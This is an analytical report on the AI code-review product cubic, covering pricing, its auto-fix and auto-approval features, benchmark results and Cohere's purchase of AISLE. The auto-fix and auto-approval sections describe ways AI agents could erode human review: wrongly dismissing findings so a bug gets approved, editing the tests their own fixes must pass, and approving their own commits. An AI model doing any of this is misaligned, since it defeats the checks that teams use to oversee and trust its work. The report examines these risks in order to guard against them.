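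| Plan | Monthly price per seat | Reviewed lines per seat | Standard reviews of this change | Ultrareviews of this change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Probably $30 | 40,000 | 33 | 11 |
| Pro | $99 | 80,000 | 66 | 22 |
| Max | $200 | 160,000 | 133 | 44 |

The Pro and Max prices come from cubic's November 2026 changelog. The Team price is less certain. cubic's *Code Review* listed it at $30 in May 2025. A more recent cubic page also lists $30 per developer, but its date, 12/2/2026, could mean either 12 February or 2 December. Vercel, a cloud hosting company whose marketplace includes cubic, still advertised Pro plans for $40 in December 2026, but that price is probably old.

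At these prices, a standard review of the shop's change uses about $0.90 of a Team seat or $1.49 of a Pro seat. Max offers no volume discount, since 80,000 lines cost $99 on Pro and $100 on Max. Pro costs more per line than Team but includes codebase scans and allows more custom agents. A company can't buy a single Pro seat to scan everyone's code, because Pro and Max require a seat for every developer who has opened at least 15 pull requests in the past 30 days.

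Coding agents can quickly use up a customer's review allowance. A company with five Team seats can have 200,000 lines reviewed in each billing period. An agent that opened ten pull requests of 1,200 lines every working day would need 240,000 lines in four weeks, not counting code submitted by human programmers.

When the allowance runs out, new reviews pause until the next billing period unless the customer buys more lines. Extra lines cost $20 per 10,000, so the agent's additional 40,000 would cost the shop $80. Customers can turn on automatic purchases, which have no spending limit unless the customer sets one, but cubic emails the account's administrators once these purchases reach $200 in a billing period.

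## How cubic fixes and approves code

cubic offers to automate fixing the problems found in code review and approving the result. Auto-fix, which was in beta in October 2026, edits the code in response to cubic's findings. Auto-approval submits the approval that many teams require before anyone can merge. A team can use either feature without the other.

### From finding to fix

Suppose cubic has reviewed the shop's discount change and commented that the total can fall below zero. A programmer clicks "Turn on auto-fix" under the review. According to cubic, its agent first reads the code to check whether the finding is real. If it is, the agent edits the code, perhaps like this:

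```
- total = price * quantity - discount
+ total = max(0, price * quantity - discount)
```

`max` picks the larger of two numbers, so a €20 discount on a €15 basket now gives a total of zero. The agent runs the shop's tests where it can, pushes a commit to the pull request's branch, and replies in the thread under the finding. Unless the team has turned off automatic reviews of new commits, the push triggers a new review, and the cycle repeats until a review finds no open problems.

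Each reply starts with one of five verdicts:

- **Confirmed:** the finding was real, and the reply names the commit that fixes it.
- **Not an issue:** the finding was wrong, or fixing it wasn't worth the risk.
- **Already fixed:** a later commit solved the problem.
- **No longer applies:** the code in question is gone.
- **Needs your input:** a person has to decide, and the reply asks a question.

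cubic resolves the thread after every verdict except "Needs your input". With "Not an issue", the fixing agent overrules cubic's own reviewer. This can filter out false positives, but if the agent is wrong, it closes the thread on a real bug.

Programmers can also request a single fix by tagging cubic in a comment. This typically takes one to three minutes, according to cubic's *Coding agents*, and the programmer can ask for the fix in a separate pull request, which is easier to inspect. cubic used to treat some ordinary replies in its threads as requests to edit code. Since 6 March 2026, according to cubic's *Changelog* (2026), it has edited code in response to comments only when they tag it.

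### When auto-fix asks a person or stops

cubic asks before making a fix that would significantly change how the pull request works or undo part of its goal, which it infers from the title and description. The finding about the shop's checkout page could lead to such a question. The simplest fix is to put `total` back in the basket reply, but if the description says that the change retires `total`, restoring it would defeat the purpose. Anyone with write access can also settle the matter in advance by replying "leave it".

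By default, someone has to turn auto-fix on for each pull request. A team can also turn it on for a whole repository and limit it by author, label, title or branch. It doesn't work on pull requests from forks because cubic can't push to forks, which are the copies of a repository that outside contributors usually work in.

Auto-fix stops after three failed runs in a row. If a programmer pushes a commit while the agent is working, cubic abandons that run and resumes after reviewing the new commit. Merging or closing the pull request turns auto-fix off. If a programmer turns it off by hand, the current run still finishes and may add another commit.

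The Team plan includes auto-fix on two pull requests per seat in each billing period, Pro on 10 and Max on 20. Within one pull request, auto-fix handles up to 100 different findings and 50 failing automated checks per period. A company with five Team seats whose coding agent opens ten pull requests a day would use up its allowance in one day. With five Max seats, the allowance would last ten days.

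### How programmers respond to AI comments

Automatic fixing makes more sense if most AI comments are worth acting on, but studies of public GitHub projects show that programmers act on AI comments much less often than on human ones.

*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) examined AI reviewers that run as GitHub Actions, which are jobs that GitHub starts automatically when something happens in a repository. Programmers changed the code after 60% of valid human comments, but after only 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool. With one tool, they acted on 12.8% of comments from requested reviews and 6.8% from automatic ones.

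*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects from 2022 to November 2025. Suggested replacement code counted as adopted only if the merged code was closer to the suggestion than to the original. Programmers adopted 16.6% of 88,011 AI suggestions and 56.5% of 25,673 human ones. The adopted AI suggestions increased the size and complexity of the code more than the adopted human ones did.

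The rates look much higher in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), a study of 54,713 AI comments in 341 Python projects. Threads were marked as resolved for 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of OpenAI Codex's. But this is a looser measure, because a programmer can also resolve a thread to dismiss a comment.

Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 67 of them the AI's suggestion was wrong, and in 112 the programmers had written the code that way on purpose. In another 114 the programmers had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved, so the measure misses some useful comments.

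An AI agent will struggle to recognise a deliberate choice if nobody has written down the reason for it. cubic therefore lets teams write instructions for its fixing agent. For example, a team can write that missing input checks in one folder don't matter because another program has already checked the data.

None of these figures is specific to cubic, and many of the comments came from models older than those available in late 2026. The low adoption rates don't prove that the suggestions programmers didn't adopt were wrong. In Zhong and colleagues' data, at least 85% of conversations started by an AI reviewer ended after its first comment, so programmers' reasons for not adopting suggestions are mostly unknown.

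There is less evidence on how coding agents respond to AI reviewers. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an AI agent reviewed agent-written code. Of these, 30.9% led directly to a related change, compared with 24.5% when AI reviewed human-written code. But in 94% of the 928, the agent was reviewing its own work. That resembles auto-fix, where cubic reviews the commits its own agent has pushed and may miss the same problems the agent missed. The team's tests are a more independent check.

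### How a pull request qualifies for approval

Auto-approval became generally available on 7 February 2026. cubic's *Auto-approval*, a guide that was still online on 1 December, describes three modes, which a team sets for each repository:

- **Disabled**, the default, means that cubic only comments.
- **Shadow** adds a note on whether cubic would have approved the change.
- **Live** lets cubic submit a real approval on GitHub.

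cubic recommends starting in shadow mode and watching a few real pull requests before going live. It added this mode on 19 April, so teams that adopted auto-approval at its general release had no such trial mode for about ten weeks.

The team also chooses an approval policy. Under "low-risk only", which cubic recommends for most repositories, an AI agent judges whether the change is safe enough to approve. "Custom" lets the team rewrite that agent's instructions, for example to approve only tests and documentation. Under "always", cubic approves any pull request with a clean review, whatever the risk.

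The approval agent reads the title, description, author and diff, but cubic may shorten a large diff. By default, any open finding blocks approval, but teams can allow approval while minor or even critical findings are open. Findings that cubic doesn't post because of its limit on inline comments never block approval, so cubic could approve a change despite a problem it found.

Fixed rules can restrict approvals further. A team can list files that cubic must never approve, or the only files it may approve. Similar rules cover authors, branches, labels and titles, so a team could limit approvals to pull requests from a bot that updates libraries. On public repositories, new settings exclude outside contributors by default, but older settings are unchanged.

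### A documentation change and a database migration

Suppose the shop uses live mode with the low-risk policy and has told cubic never to approve changes to any file in the migrations folder (`migrations/**`).

A programmer corrects a help page that says discount codes last 60 days, but they last only 30. The pull request changes one line in `docs/discounts.md`. cubic finds no problems, no rule blocks approval and the agent rates the change low-risk, so cubic approves it. If the automated checks pass and the shop requires only one approval, the programmer can merge the change without waiting for a colleague.

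The programmer then opens a pull request with a database migration, a script that changes how a database is organised. The script deletes an old column of coupon codes from the orders table. Even if cubic finds nothing wrong with it, cubic leaves a comment and a person has to approve the change, because the file is in the migrations folder. Programmers can undo most code changes by restoring the old version, but recovering a deleted column requires a backup. If the programmer had put both changes in one pull request, the migration would have blocked approval of the help page too.

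The shop had to write the migrations rule itself. Without it, the AI agent would have decided whether deleting the column was low-risk, and under "always", a clean review would have been enough for approval. The rule also misses any migration saved in another folder. Allowing approvals only for `docs/**` would be safer, because it blocks approval of everything the shop hasn't listed.

Companies don't agree on what counts as low-risk. Benjamin Stark of the software company Ona describes a policy that requires a person to review every database migration and any change to login rules, infrastructure or the configuration of automated checks. Camunda's *Monorepo DevOps Team Processes* normally requires a second person to review each change, but makes an exception for low-risk changes that AI has reviewed. Those low-risk changes include documentation, configuration changes and simple fixes to automated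 jobs. Ona would require a person to review some of those configuration changes and fixes.

### How a dismissed finding leads to approval

A finding stops blocking approval when a commit fixes it, or when someone resolves its thread or replies that it is wrong. Both the pull request's author and a coding agent working on the change can dismiss findings this way. cubic announced this option as "Your coding agent can push back on cubic". Previously, cubic ignored replies from people without a cubic account, and the pull request stayed blocked.

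In live mode, cubic waits about ten seconds after the last blocking finding is gone before reconsidering approval. Under the low-risk and custom policies, the approval agent compares each dismissed finding and the latest reply with the diff, and can still request human review. Under the "always" policy, resolving the last thread is enough for approval unless another rule blocks it. For example, if cubic warns that the shop's total can be negative and the coding agent wrongly replies that an earlier check prevents this, cubic could approve the bug without a person reading the exchange.

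### Write access and branch protection

To do all this, cubic asks for six write permissions on GitHub:

- **Code**, to push fixes to a pull request's branch or create a separate pull request for them.
- **Pull requests**, to post comments, resolve threads and open pull requests.
- **Checks**, to show whether its review passed or failed.
- **Issues**, to record findings as tasks if the team wants that.
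- **Actions**, which lets it see the results of automated tests.
- **Workflows**, to push fixes that change the files defining those automated jobs.

cubic's explanation for the Actions permission covers only reading results, although the permission also includes writing. The Workflows permission needs particular care, because an agent that can edit these files can change the tests its own fixes have to pass.

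cubic promises never to push directly to the main branch. A team can enforce this with branch protection, GitHub's rules on what may enter a branch, and cubic recommends doing so. These rules can block direct commits, require tests to pass, and require approval from a "code owner", a person or team assigned to particular files. cubic's approval doesn't override any of them. A code owner for the workflow files would therefore see any attempt to weaken the tests before it reached the main branch.

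Branch protection doesn't guarantee that a person reads the code. If a rule requires only one approval, from anyone, cubic's may be enough, and cubic says it keeps auto-approval off by default "to prevent bypassing branch protection rules". GitHub also has a rule that someone other than the last person to push must approve the latest changes, which should stop cubic from approving its own final fix.

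GitHub marks cubic's commits as "Verified" because cubic signs them. The label confirms where a commit came from, and a commit can have it even if nobody has checked the code.

### Does anyone still read the code?

With both features on, a coding agent can write a change, and cubic can review, fix and approve it. A person might only click the merge button. This conflicts with cubic's guidance for programmers using its coding agent, which is to always review AI-generated code before merging.

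GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* argues that human reviewers know things that coding agents don't, such as a team's past incidents and constraints that nobody has recorded in the repository. A colleague at the shop might remember that a similar change overcharged customers last December. That knowledge can't help if no colleague looks at the pull request.

Much agent-written code already gets no recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub. About 61% had no review. Of the rest, 59% had only AI reviewers and 10% had only human ones. Overall, a person reviewed about 16%. Some people may have read a change without leaving a review, and the figures include unmerged pull requests.

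The difference almost disappears in projects where both agents and people submit code. In the study, a person reviewed about 30% of agent-written pull requests in these projects and 31% of human-written ones. The low overall figure may therefore depend more on which projects use agents than on how reviewers treat agents' code. However, about 26% of people's comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% on human-written ones.

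cubic argues that reviewers should spend their time on changes that need judgement, such as product logic, security and data models. The best evidence for this comes from Vercel, in Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. Vercel had required human approval for every change to one of its largest repositories, but people approved over half of them without a comment. It then had an AI model label each pull request as high or low risk, and let its own agent approve the low-risk ones.

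Vercel later reverted none of the 671 low-risk pull requests that skipped human review and two of the 513 low-risk ones that people reviewed. The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9, and large, high-risk changes got their first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7. The only rollback that involved an incident followed a change that the model had labelled high-risk and a person had approved.

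These results support skipping human review for small, reversible changes, but they don't show that doing so is harmless. Engineers chose which low-risk changes to send for review, so the reviewed and unreviewed changes may have differed in risk. Reverts also miss bugs that nobody noticed or that someone fixed later. The model labelled 92% of security changes as high-risk, so the other 8% could have skipped review unless another rule caught them. Vercel also sells the agent it tested.

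Human review is also an imperfect safeguard. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* cites research in which people judged AI-written code by how readable or plausible it looked, or whether it passed its tests, rather than whether it was correct. A colleague's hurried approval may add little to cubic's approval.

Some competitors are more cautious than cubic. Greptile's *Auto-approve PRs* describes a similar feature that is still in beta and recommends it only for low-risk changes. According to Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, findings from the company's review service don't approve or block a pull request on their own.

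cubic's defaults protect teams that never turn auto-approval on. After that, the protection depends mostly on the team's choices, because shadow mode is only a recommendation and the team has to list its own sensitive files. The Vercel results give some support to the low-risk policy, but none to "always", because Vercel kept human approval for high-risk changes. cubic's analytics page shows the share of merged pull requests that a teammate reviewed, so a team can at least see whether that share falls after it goes live.

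## How well cubic finds bugs

In April 2026, cubic came first in a public test of AI code reviewers, and by late July it was third in another part of the same test. Both rankings use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose the online shop's code has 50 known problems and an AI reviewer posts 40 comments on it. 24 comments each identify a different known problem, and the other 16 don't match any of them.

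Precision is the share of comments that match a known problem, here 24 out of 40, or 0.60. Recall is the share of known problems that the reviewer found, here 24 out of 50, or 0.48.

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
   = 2 × 0.60 × 0.48 / (0.60 + 0.48)
   ≈ 0.53
```

An ordinary average would give 0.54, nearly the same as F1, but the two differ much more when either precision or recall is very low. A reviewer that posted a single correct comment would have a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.02. The average of those is 0.51, but F1 is only 0.04. A tool therefore can't get a high F1 by posting almost no comments or by commenting on every line.

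F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, while the variant F0.5 gives more weight to precision and F2 gives more to recall. The reviewer in the example scores 0.57 on F0.5 and 0.50 on F2. A small team tired of false alarms might choose a tool by its F0.5 score, while a bank worried about missing a vulnerability might prefer F2.

### How Code Review Bench works

The test is Code Review Bench. Martian, an AI research company that doesn't sell a review tool, released it in early 2026. The benchmark has an offline and an online part, and a tool can score very differently on the two.

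In the offline part, every tool reviews the same 50 pull requests. According to Martian's *Code Review Bench*, they come from five open-source projects (Sentry, Grafana, Cal.com, Discourse and Keycloak). For each pull request, people have checked a list of "golden comments", the problems a good reviewer should find, and labelled each by severity. An AI judge decides whether the tool's comments describe the same problems as those on the list, even if the wording differs. Precision and recall then work as in the example above.

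The online part has no such list. Every day it collects recent pull requests from public GitHub projects where an AI reviewer has commented, and checks what the programmers did next. According to *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), the AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, lists the tool's suggestions, lists the problems that programmers fixed afterwards, and matches the two lists.

Suppose cubic comments on the shop's negative total and on an unclear variable name. The programmer fixes the total, ignores the name, and also fixes a wrong tax rate that cubic missed. One of cubic's two suggestions matches a fix, so online precision is 0.50. One of the programmer's two fixes matches a suggestion, so online recall is also 0.50. A bug that neither cubic nor the programmer noticed doesn't affect either score.

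Over half of the merged pull requests in the data had no human activity after the AI review, so it was impossible to tell whether the programmer had rejected the comments or never read them. Martian's default filters exclude these pull requests and any opened by bots, and limit how many can come from one author in one repository. Together, the filters leave about 41% of the data.

Kodus, which also works on AI code review, has a benchmark with almost the same name. Qodo's *AI Code Review Benchmarks* describes a CodeReviewBench with 30 pull requests and 95 confirmed bugs. That benchmark compares AI models inside a single review system and doesn't rank finished products such as cubic.

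### cubic's offline score

The offline score appears in the chart that Dominguez reproduced in April. cubic had an F1 of about 61%, followed by Cursor's BugBot at 45%, Greptile at 41%, Claude Code at 37%, Gemini at 34%, CodeRabbit at 31% and Graphite at 16%. The chart has no "offline" label, but the competitors' scores match earlier offline results. cubic leads BugBot by 16 points on the chart and BugBot leads last-placed Graphite by 29, which contradicts Dominguez's statement that cubic's lead was the larger of the two.

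The chart also leaves out some of cubic's strongest competitors. A March table in *AI Code Review Benchmark* (Sood, 2026) includes three tools that scored above 50%: Qodo Extended at 64.3%, Augment at 53.8% and CodeAnt AI, Sood's employer, at 51.7%. These are offline scores on the 50 pull requests, although Sood presents them as results from more than 200,000 real pull requests. If Augment's score had not changed by April, it was second to cubic among products on general sale, about seven points behind.

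Qodo Extended had a higher score than cubic's 61%, but Qodo described it as a research preview. Qodo's production version scored 47.9%.

In Sood's table, cubic ranked seventh, with an F1 of 41.8%. It had the highest recall of any tool listed, 69.3%, but a precision of only 29.9%. The reference list had 136 problems, so cubic found about 94 of them and posted about 315 comments. That is about six comments per pull request, of which about two matched a problem on the list.

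A month later, cubic's F1 was 19 points higher. Most of the gain probably came from precision, because even a tool with perfect recall needs a precision of about 44% to reach an F1 of 61%. cubic may have improved its filtering of weak comments, or Martian may have tested a newer version or changed the reference list. Qodo reports 173 golden comments, while Zhang and colleagues report 136, so the list seems to have varied. Offline scores from different months are therefore only roughly comparable.

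### cubic's online score and the latest standings

cubic also led the online part that spring. Zhang and colleagues report these results for 21 March to 20 April 2026, in percent:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | cubic 75.5 | Greptile 72.6 | Cursor 68.6 |
| F0.5 | cubic 67.2 | Greptile 60.9 | Gemini 59.5 |
| F1 | cubic 57.6 | Qodo 53.0 | Gemini 52.8 |
| F2 | CodeRabbit 50.8 | cubic 50.5 | Qodo 49.3 |
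| Recall | CodeRabbit 49.9 | Qodo 47.2 | cubic 46.6 |

A team that mainly wanted to avoid false alarms would have chosen cubic. CodeRabbit was narrowly the best choice for a team that mainly wanted to avoid missing bugs. Ten of the 15 tools ranked in the top five on at least one measure.

cubic's online results look like the reverse of its March offline results, with high precision and modest recall. One reason is who decides what counts as a problem. Programmers fix what matters to them at the time, while the people who wrote the golden comments tried to list everything. Online scores also reflect the settings each team has chosen, and offline scores reflect the defaults.

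*Greptile Ranks #1 on Martian's AI Code Review Benchmark* (Butler, 2026), a post by one of cubic's competitors, gives the latest standings. On 30 July, Greptile led the online part with an F1 of 60.8%, ahead of OpenAI's Codex at 59.4%, cubic at 58.7%, Devin at 58.6% and CodeRabbit at 57.5%. cubic's precision was 72.6% and its recall was 49.3%.

Although cubic's F1 rose by about a point after April, it fell from first place to third within four months because competitors improved more. Greptile's F1 rose from 49% to nearly 61%, Codex's from 45% to 59% and Devin's from 41% to 59%. The gap between first and fifth place narrowed from almost six points in spring to just over three by the end of July.

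The lead had also changed before. *CodeRabbit tops the first independent AI code review benchmark* (Bansal, 2026) reported that CodeRabbit led the online part in January and February with an F1 of 51.2%. But *Stop "Vibe Merging"* (shmulc) found that Baz, a small Israeli startup, had 52.5%. Baz's score came from 790 pull requests and CodeRabbit's from nearly 300,000, so whether Baz led depended on how many pull requests a tool needed to qualify.

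### Security flaws and other categories

cubic joined Cohere to set up a secure coding team, so its results on vulnerabilities are especially relevant. CodeAnt AI's *The #1 Ranked AI Code Reviewer* includes a chart of Martian's results for security problems, in which cubic came fourth:

| Tool | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAnt AI | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Qodo Extended | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
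| Claude Code Reviewer | 57.1% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| cubic | 54.5% | 37.5% | 100% |

Every recall figure on that page's leaderboard is a multiple of one third, which suggests that the test had only three security problems. If so, cubic found all three and posted five comments that matched none of them, while CodeAnt AI found two and posted one such comment. Many security teams would prefer cubic's result, because an extra comment takes a few minutes to check and a missed vulnerability can do far more harm. On F2, cubic would score 75% and CodeAnt AI 67%. With only three problems, however, one lucky find could change the order.

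The page is undated but probably describes cubic as it was in March, because cubic is not in the top five for medium and large pull requests, where the fifth-placed tool scored only 45.1%. cubic was also outside the top five for finding leaks of personal data through logs, but third for spotting missing tests.

Like CodeAnt AI, other vendors pick categories they win. Qodo announced that it was first on the "toughest bugs", with a recall of 85.7%, the score a tool would get for finding six of seven problems. Baz pointed to its first place in precision, and CodeRabbit highlighted its recall. cubic makes a broader claim in its listing on Vercel's software marketplace, *#1 ranked AI code reviews*, where it says it is first "on every independent benchmark". By 30 July, that was no longer true of the online part of Martian's benchmark.

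The size of a pull request matters more than the type of bug. Online, tools' F1 was nearly 28 points lower on pull requests of at least 1,000 lines than on those of 50 lines or fewer, almost entirely because they missed more problems. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern across tools. Teams whose coding agents open very large pull requests should expect cubic to perform worse than its average score.

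### How far to trust the benchmark

The offline set is small, so finding one more problem raises a tool's recall by 0.7 points. When Zhang and colleagues ran an experimental reviewer on the set, the standard error of its recall was 4.1 points. The three-point gap between Qodo Extended and cubic could easily be due to chance, but cubic's 16-point lead over BugBot is harder to explain that way.

Martian addresses this with the online part of its benchmark, which had been used to evaluate more than 500,000 pull requests by November. The typical margin of error is about one point, so cubic's 4.6-point lead in spring was probably real, but its 0.1-point lead over Devin in July was effectively a tie.

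Because the 50 pull requests are public, an AI model may also have seen them during training, along with the later commits that fixed their bugs. Martian acknowledges this risk. The same problem affected SWE-bench Verified, the standard test of AI coding until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped using it because models could reproduce the official fixes word for word. The online part largely avoids the problem because its pull requests are new.

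Cubic may also have a milder form of familiarity with the benchmark's code. Cal.com, one of the five projects, was among its first users, so the founders may have tuned their product on similar code. The benchmark runs on copies of the pull requests in a separate GitHub organisation, which should at least prevent cubic from using anything it had learned and stored for Cal.com.

The reference list is incomplete as well. Greptile collected the 50 pull requests, and Augment expanded the list of known problems. Both companies sell reviewers that Martian ranks. Qodo complained that the only tool consistently ahead of it was made by a company whose own benchmark supplied the data. Martian says it audited and revised the list, but its paper has one co-author from Greptile and one from Augment. The paper also thanks Sanglé-Ferrière and people from CodeRabbit, Qodo and Baz for feedback on the benchmark's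 design.

Zhang and colleagues found 41 groups of similar comments in which at least three tools raised a concern missing from the benchmark's list of problems. They also found six listed problems that none of 20 tools caught. The benchmark counts a real bug outside the list as a false positive, so tools that comment often are penalized most. cubic's 29.9% precision in March was therefore probably too low. Martian uses disagreements between the benchmark's two parts to find where the list needs work.

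The AI judge makes mistakes too. Experts repeated 125 of its online matching decisions and were sure of their answer in 111 cases. They agreed with the judge in 95 of those, or 85.6%. In the rest, the judge missed nine matches and made seven wrong ones. Judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed closely with each other when given the same lists. They agreed less when each made its own lists, and the experts didn't check how the lists were made. An AI judge may also overlook the same problems as the AI reviewers it scores, and agreement between judges wouldn't reveal that.

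A bigger problem for the online part is that a programmer's response doesn't always show whether a comment was right. Programmers ignore some correct comments, act on others in a later pull request, and sometimes accept convenient suggestions that don't fix a bug. Qodo argues that the online figures are evidence of adoption and shouldn't be called precision and recall, since nobody knows how many bugs the code contained.

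Martian tested this by asking experts to assess 150 comments without seeing how the programmers had responded. The experts judged that 60.7% identified real problems. Tools that did well with the experts also tended to have high online precision. Across 11 tools, the rank correlation was 0.69, where 1 would mean the same order. This supports using online precision to sort tools into better and worse, but it provides little evidence about cubic itself, because only six of the 150 comments were cubic's. The experts judged four of those six accurate.

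Online comparisons also involve different code for each tool. A tool popular with people working alone may get easier code to review than one used by large teams. Zhang and colleagues adjusted precision for nine such differences, including the programming language and the size of the change, and the ranking stayed much the same. With the strictest filters, which keep only projects with several contributors and an active human reviewer, Augment moved to the top. Those projects are probably the closest public match for the banks and public bodies that Cohere sells to, although Zhang and colleagues warn against applying any of the results to private company code.

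The two parts of the benchmark rank tools similarly on precision but not on F1. Across 11 tools, the rank correlation for F1 was −0.05, so a tool's rank in one part didn't help predict its rank in the other. cubic's lead in both parts in April is therefore more impressive. For most other tools, a claim to be "first on Martian's benchmark" is hard to interpret unless it names the part, the measure and the month.

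### The reviewer and the model behind it

cubic relies on models from other companies, so part of its score belongs to them. Two experiments on the offline set suggest how much the surrounding software matters.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested two Anthropic models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an F1 score of 36.4%, and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 27.1%. Sonnet was slightly more precise but found 30 problems, compared with Haiku's 56. A stronger model isn't always a better reviewer, because it may be too cautious about commenting.

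Zhang and colleagues built a basic review system and ran it with three combinations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each combination found a different set of 48 problems. In a simpler system that read the code change in a single pass, recall varied by 15 points depending on the model. The choice of model therefore seems to matter less in some designs than others.

cubic's 61% is well above what either Claude model achieved in that test, so its own tools, instructions and filters probably account for much of the result. Nobody outside the company knows which models it used in April, however, and some may have been stronger than these two. If Cohere replaced them with its own, cubic's existing scores would no longer describe the product.

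### cubic's own claims

The company's most quoted speed claim is that teams ship code 28% faster after two weeks with cubic. The figure comes from a customer story by Anthropic, cubic's supplier. The story doesn't include the number of teams, the method of measurement, or a comparison with teams without cubic over the same two weeks. A team that buys an AI reviewer may have started using coding agents at about the same time, which would also increase the amount of code it ships.

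G2's *cubic Reviews*, a product listing that carries the company's own description, says instead that teams merge pull requests 48% faster. Both figures could be true, because shipping code and merging a pull request are different things, but G2 gives no method either.

The Anthropic story also says that cubic delivers a first review in two minutes instead of two hours, or "60x faster" feedback. This compares the wait for an AI review with the wait for a colleague's. The programmer gets comments sooner, but if the team still requires human approval, that approval may take as long as before.

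A third claim in that story, that 98% of cubic's comments receive positive feedback, fits poorly with cubic's later numbers. In a January 2026 blog post on cubic 2.0, the company reported that its "upvote ratio" had risen from 1.05 to 1.47 in three months. If that means upvotes per downvote, the share of positive votes rose from about 51% to about 60%. The 98% figure may cover a smaller group of customers or measure something other than votes.

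According to the same post, programmers addressed 60% of cubic's comments in later commits, up from 20% three months before, and the median review took half as long. Martian's data gives some support to the 60% figure. cubic's online precision, a similar measure, was 75.5% in spring, although Martian counted only public projects where someone had responded to the review.

cubic also compared itself with competitors in repositories that ran both tools. It reported finding 50% more unique issues that programmers went on to fix than CodeRabbit did, and twice as many as Cursor. This design has an advantage over Martian's online part, because both tools read the same code. But cubic didn't publish the number of repositories, and all of them belonged to teams that had chosen to install cubic. Martian's online results point the other way on CodeRabbit, whose recall was about three points higher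 than cubic's that spring.

Vendors often win their own comparisons. DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* criticises Qodo's benchmark, for example, because an AI model invented the bugs and inserted them into real pull requests. These bugs may be easier or harder to find than those programmers write by accident.

Dominguez claims that cubic caught 11 critical vulnerabilities in a Cloudflare plugin that human reviewers had missed. The quotation offered as support, from Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, doesn't mention cubic. Rauch writes of one newly disclosed vulnerability "in addition to the 10 we reported", which suggests that Vercel reported most of them. cubic may still have helped to find them.

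### AI review inside real companies

Studies of other AI reviewers give some idea of whether cubic's claims are realistic. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) asked experienced developers at the telecommunications company to judge AI reviews of ten pieces of its code. The models were prompted to critically review one method, a named block of code, in under 50 words. The developers criticised some reviews as irrelevant or too long, and others for getting variable types and inputs wrong. cubic can look up a variable's type elsewhere in the repository, so it should make fewer errors about types.

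Ten pieces of code are also too few to measure how often a tool is wrong. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, by Lu, Jiang and colleagues, criticizes research that tests AI on isolated snippets and scores a review by how closely its wording resembles a human's. A comment can resemble the human one and still miss the bug. The researchers used C++ code from the recommendation service of a company with nearly 400 million daily users, and made finding defects the goal.

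The closest parallel to cubic's speed claim comes from Atlassian, which makes the task tracker Jira. Atlassian reported that its own AI reviewer, Rovo Dev, cut pull request cycle time, roughly the time from opening a pull request to merging it, by 30.8%. The work appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering, so it has faced more outside scrutiny than a customer story, although Atlassian also sells the tool.

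Atlassian's result makes a gain of about 28% believable for cubic, at least in a team that waits a long time for reviews, but it can't confirm cubic's figure because the tool and the company are different. He and colleagues' finding that AI-written code merges more slowly doesn't contradict Atlassian's result, because they compared code by who wrote it, while Atlassian studied the effect of an AI reviewer.

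A shorter cycle time also doesn't mean fewer bugs reach customers. A team can merge faster because an AI reviewer catches mistakes early, or because its people have stopped reading the code as carefully. To tell which, a company would have to count the bugs that turn up in merged code over a period of months, with and without the AI reviewer.

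## The AISLE acquisition

cubic checks code before it becomes part of a program, while AISLE looks for security flaws in programs that people already use. AISLE, with its team of 50, was probably the larger of the two companies.

### From letter of intent to completion

Ondrej Vlcek, Jaya Baloo and Stanislav Fort founded AISLE in 2024 and worked in secret for about a year before announcing it. Vlcek, the chief executive, had run the Czech antivirus company Avast. Fort was chief technology officer and chief scientist. The company had offices in San Francisco and Prague.

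The talks with Cohere grew out of work with a customer, Brejlová reported in *Ondřej Vlček znovu oficiálně ve světové kybernetické lize*, an article for the Czech technology site Lupa. Vlcek said the two teams gradually found that their technologies complemented each other.

On 15 October 2026 Cohere announced that it had signed a letter of intent to buy AISLE. Such a letter describes a deal that both companies intend to complete, but either can usually still withdraw. Cohere did not reveal the deal's price, structure or expected closing date, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI firm Cohere to buy cybersecurity company Aisle* (2026).

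The deal took less than a month to close, and its price has not been disclosed. On 10 November AISLE announced that Cohere had formally acquired it and that it would serve customers as Cohere Cyber "from today". Cohere announced the completion three days later, in the same post as the cubic purchase. Unlike AISLE's customers, cubic's do not know which business now serves them.

### The founders' new jobs and Cohere Cyber

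The three founders went to different parts of Cohere. Vlcek became senior vice president in charge of Cohere Cyber, the new business that sells security products and services. Baloo became Cohere's first chief information security officer, responsible for protecting the company itself. Brejlová reports in *Kanadský globální hráč dokončil akvizici českého startupu Aisle* that Baloo is also chief information officer, a title missing from Cohere's own announcements.

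Fort became vice president for AI security. He leads research in that field and works with Ivan Zhang, Cohere's chief technology officer, on connecting it to the training of Cohere's models. Security flaws make useful exercises for a model because a computer can often check the answer by running the attack. Cohere plans to explore whether such problems can help it evaluate and improve future models. If they can, AISLE's research could be as valuable to Cohere as AISLE's product.

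Cohere also promised a "substantial long-term investment" in Prague, which is to become its global centre for AI cybersecurity. It did not give an amount, and Brejlová notes that Vlcek did not say how many people the new division would employ.

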